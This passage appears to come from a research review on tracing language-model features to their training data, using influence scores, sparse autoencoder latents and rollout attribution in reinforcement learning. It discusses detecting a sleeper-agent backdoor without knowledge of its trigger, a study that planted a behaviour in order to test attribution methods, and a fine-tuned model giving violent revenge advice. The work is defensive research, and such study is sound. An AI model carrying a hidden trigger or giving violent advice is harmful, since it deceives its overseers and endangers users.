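The choice of target can change which latents an influence analysis finds. In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The researchers grouped the influential training data by sparse autoencoder latents. Using ordinary influence, they found latents for legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while using influence on the "evil" direction, they found latents for criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

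### When the direction has the wrong name

The name given to a direction doesn't affect the scores. Suppose a direction named "harmful" is 0.8 parts sarcasm and 0.6 parts harm. A harmless film review with sarcasm strength 2 and harm strength 0 scores 1.6, while dangerous advice in a neutral tone, with sarcasm strength 0 and harm strength 2, scores 1.2. A developer who removed the top-ranked examples would mostly make the model less sarcastic.

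The names given to latents are often wrong or irrelevant. Vetter and colleagues chose 126 latents whose names suggested a role in misbehaviour, but only 25 (about 20 per cent) caused it when strengthened. Selecting by name still worked much better than chance, since random latents from the same pool almost never caused misbehaviour. Researchers who select by name can also miss useful latents. One of the ten strongest in the OpenAI study represented mixed fiction and narration, which doesn't suggest misbehaviour.

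Steering with the direction before tracing it would catch many of these errors. Retraining without the traced data is a further check, if researchers score the model's behaviour as well as its projection onto the direction. In the example above, removing the sarcastic reviews would lower the projection, but the model would still give dangerous advice.

Researchers can also choose a direction without relying on a name. *Concept Influence* did this for a sleeper agent with 33 million parameters. Without using any knowledge of the trigger, it picked latents whose directions turned sharply in a staged comparison like the one by Bricken and colleagues. Influence on these latents still distinguished the sleeper-agent examples from harmless ones, with an area under the precision–recall curve of up to 0.946, where 1 is perfect. However, the staged comparison used the sleeper-agent data.

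### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text. It produces several attempts at a task, called *rollouts* or episodes, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. This complicates tracing a feature's origin, because removing one rollout from training changes the model, which then generates different rollouts.

Sparse autoencoders can at least show what changed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed the same latents through 13 checkpoints and found that only about ten latents changed substantially. The largest change in a latent's average activation was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27. The latents that grew stronger mostly represented formatting and the structure of step-by-step reasoning. As with the persona latents, a fixed dictionary would miss any feature it had no latent for.

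*SAEPO* (2026) uses latents from a fixed dictionary during training to set how much credit each token in a rollout gets. This influences what the model learns, but it doesn't trace a feature to the rollouts that strengthened it.

Other work traces performance to whole rollouts. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, compare the gradient from each episode with the gradient from a set of good worked solutions:

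$$\text{score}(z) = \nabla_\theta L(z) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\text{good solutions})$$

The method discards episodes with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. Models trained this way usually reasoned better than models trained on every episode. One model's share of exactly correct answers on grade-school maths problems rose from 40.3 to 46.1 per cent. Using the projection onto a latent as the score's target could turn the score into a test of the latent's origin, much as *Concept Influence* does for fine-tuning.

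Any such test would need strong controls. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and checked whether attribution methods could find the training steps responsible. Ranking the steps by gradient size, without any information about the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. On two of three seeds, it matched or beat the best method that targeted the behaviour. A more specific signal held on all three seeds, which was the similarity in direction between the gradient from the trigger's tokens and a target built from places where the behaviour occurred.
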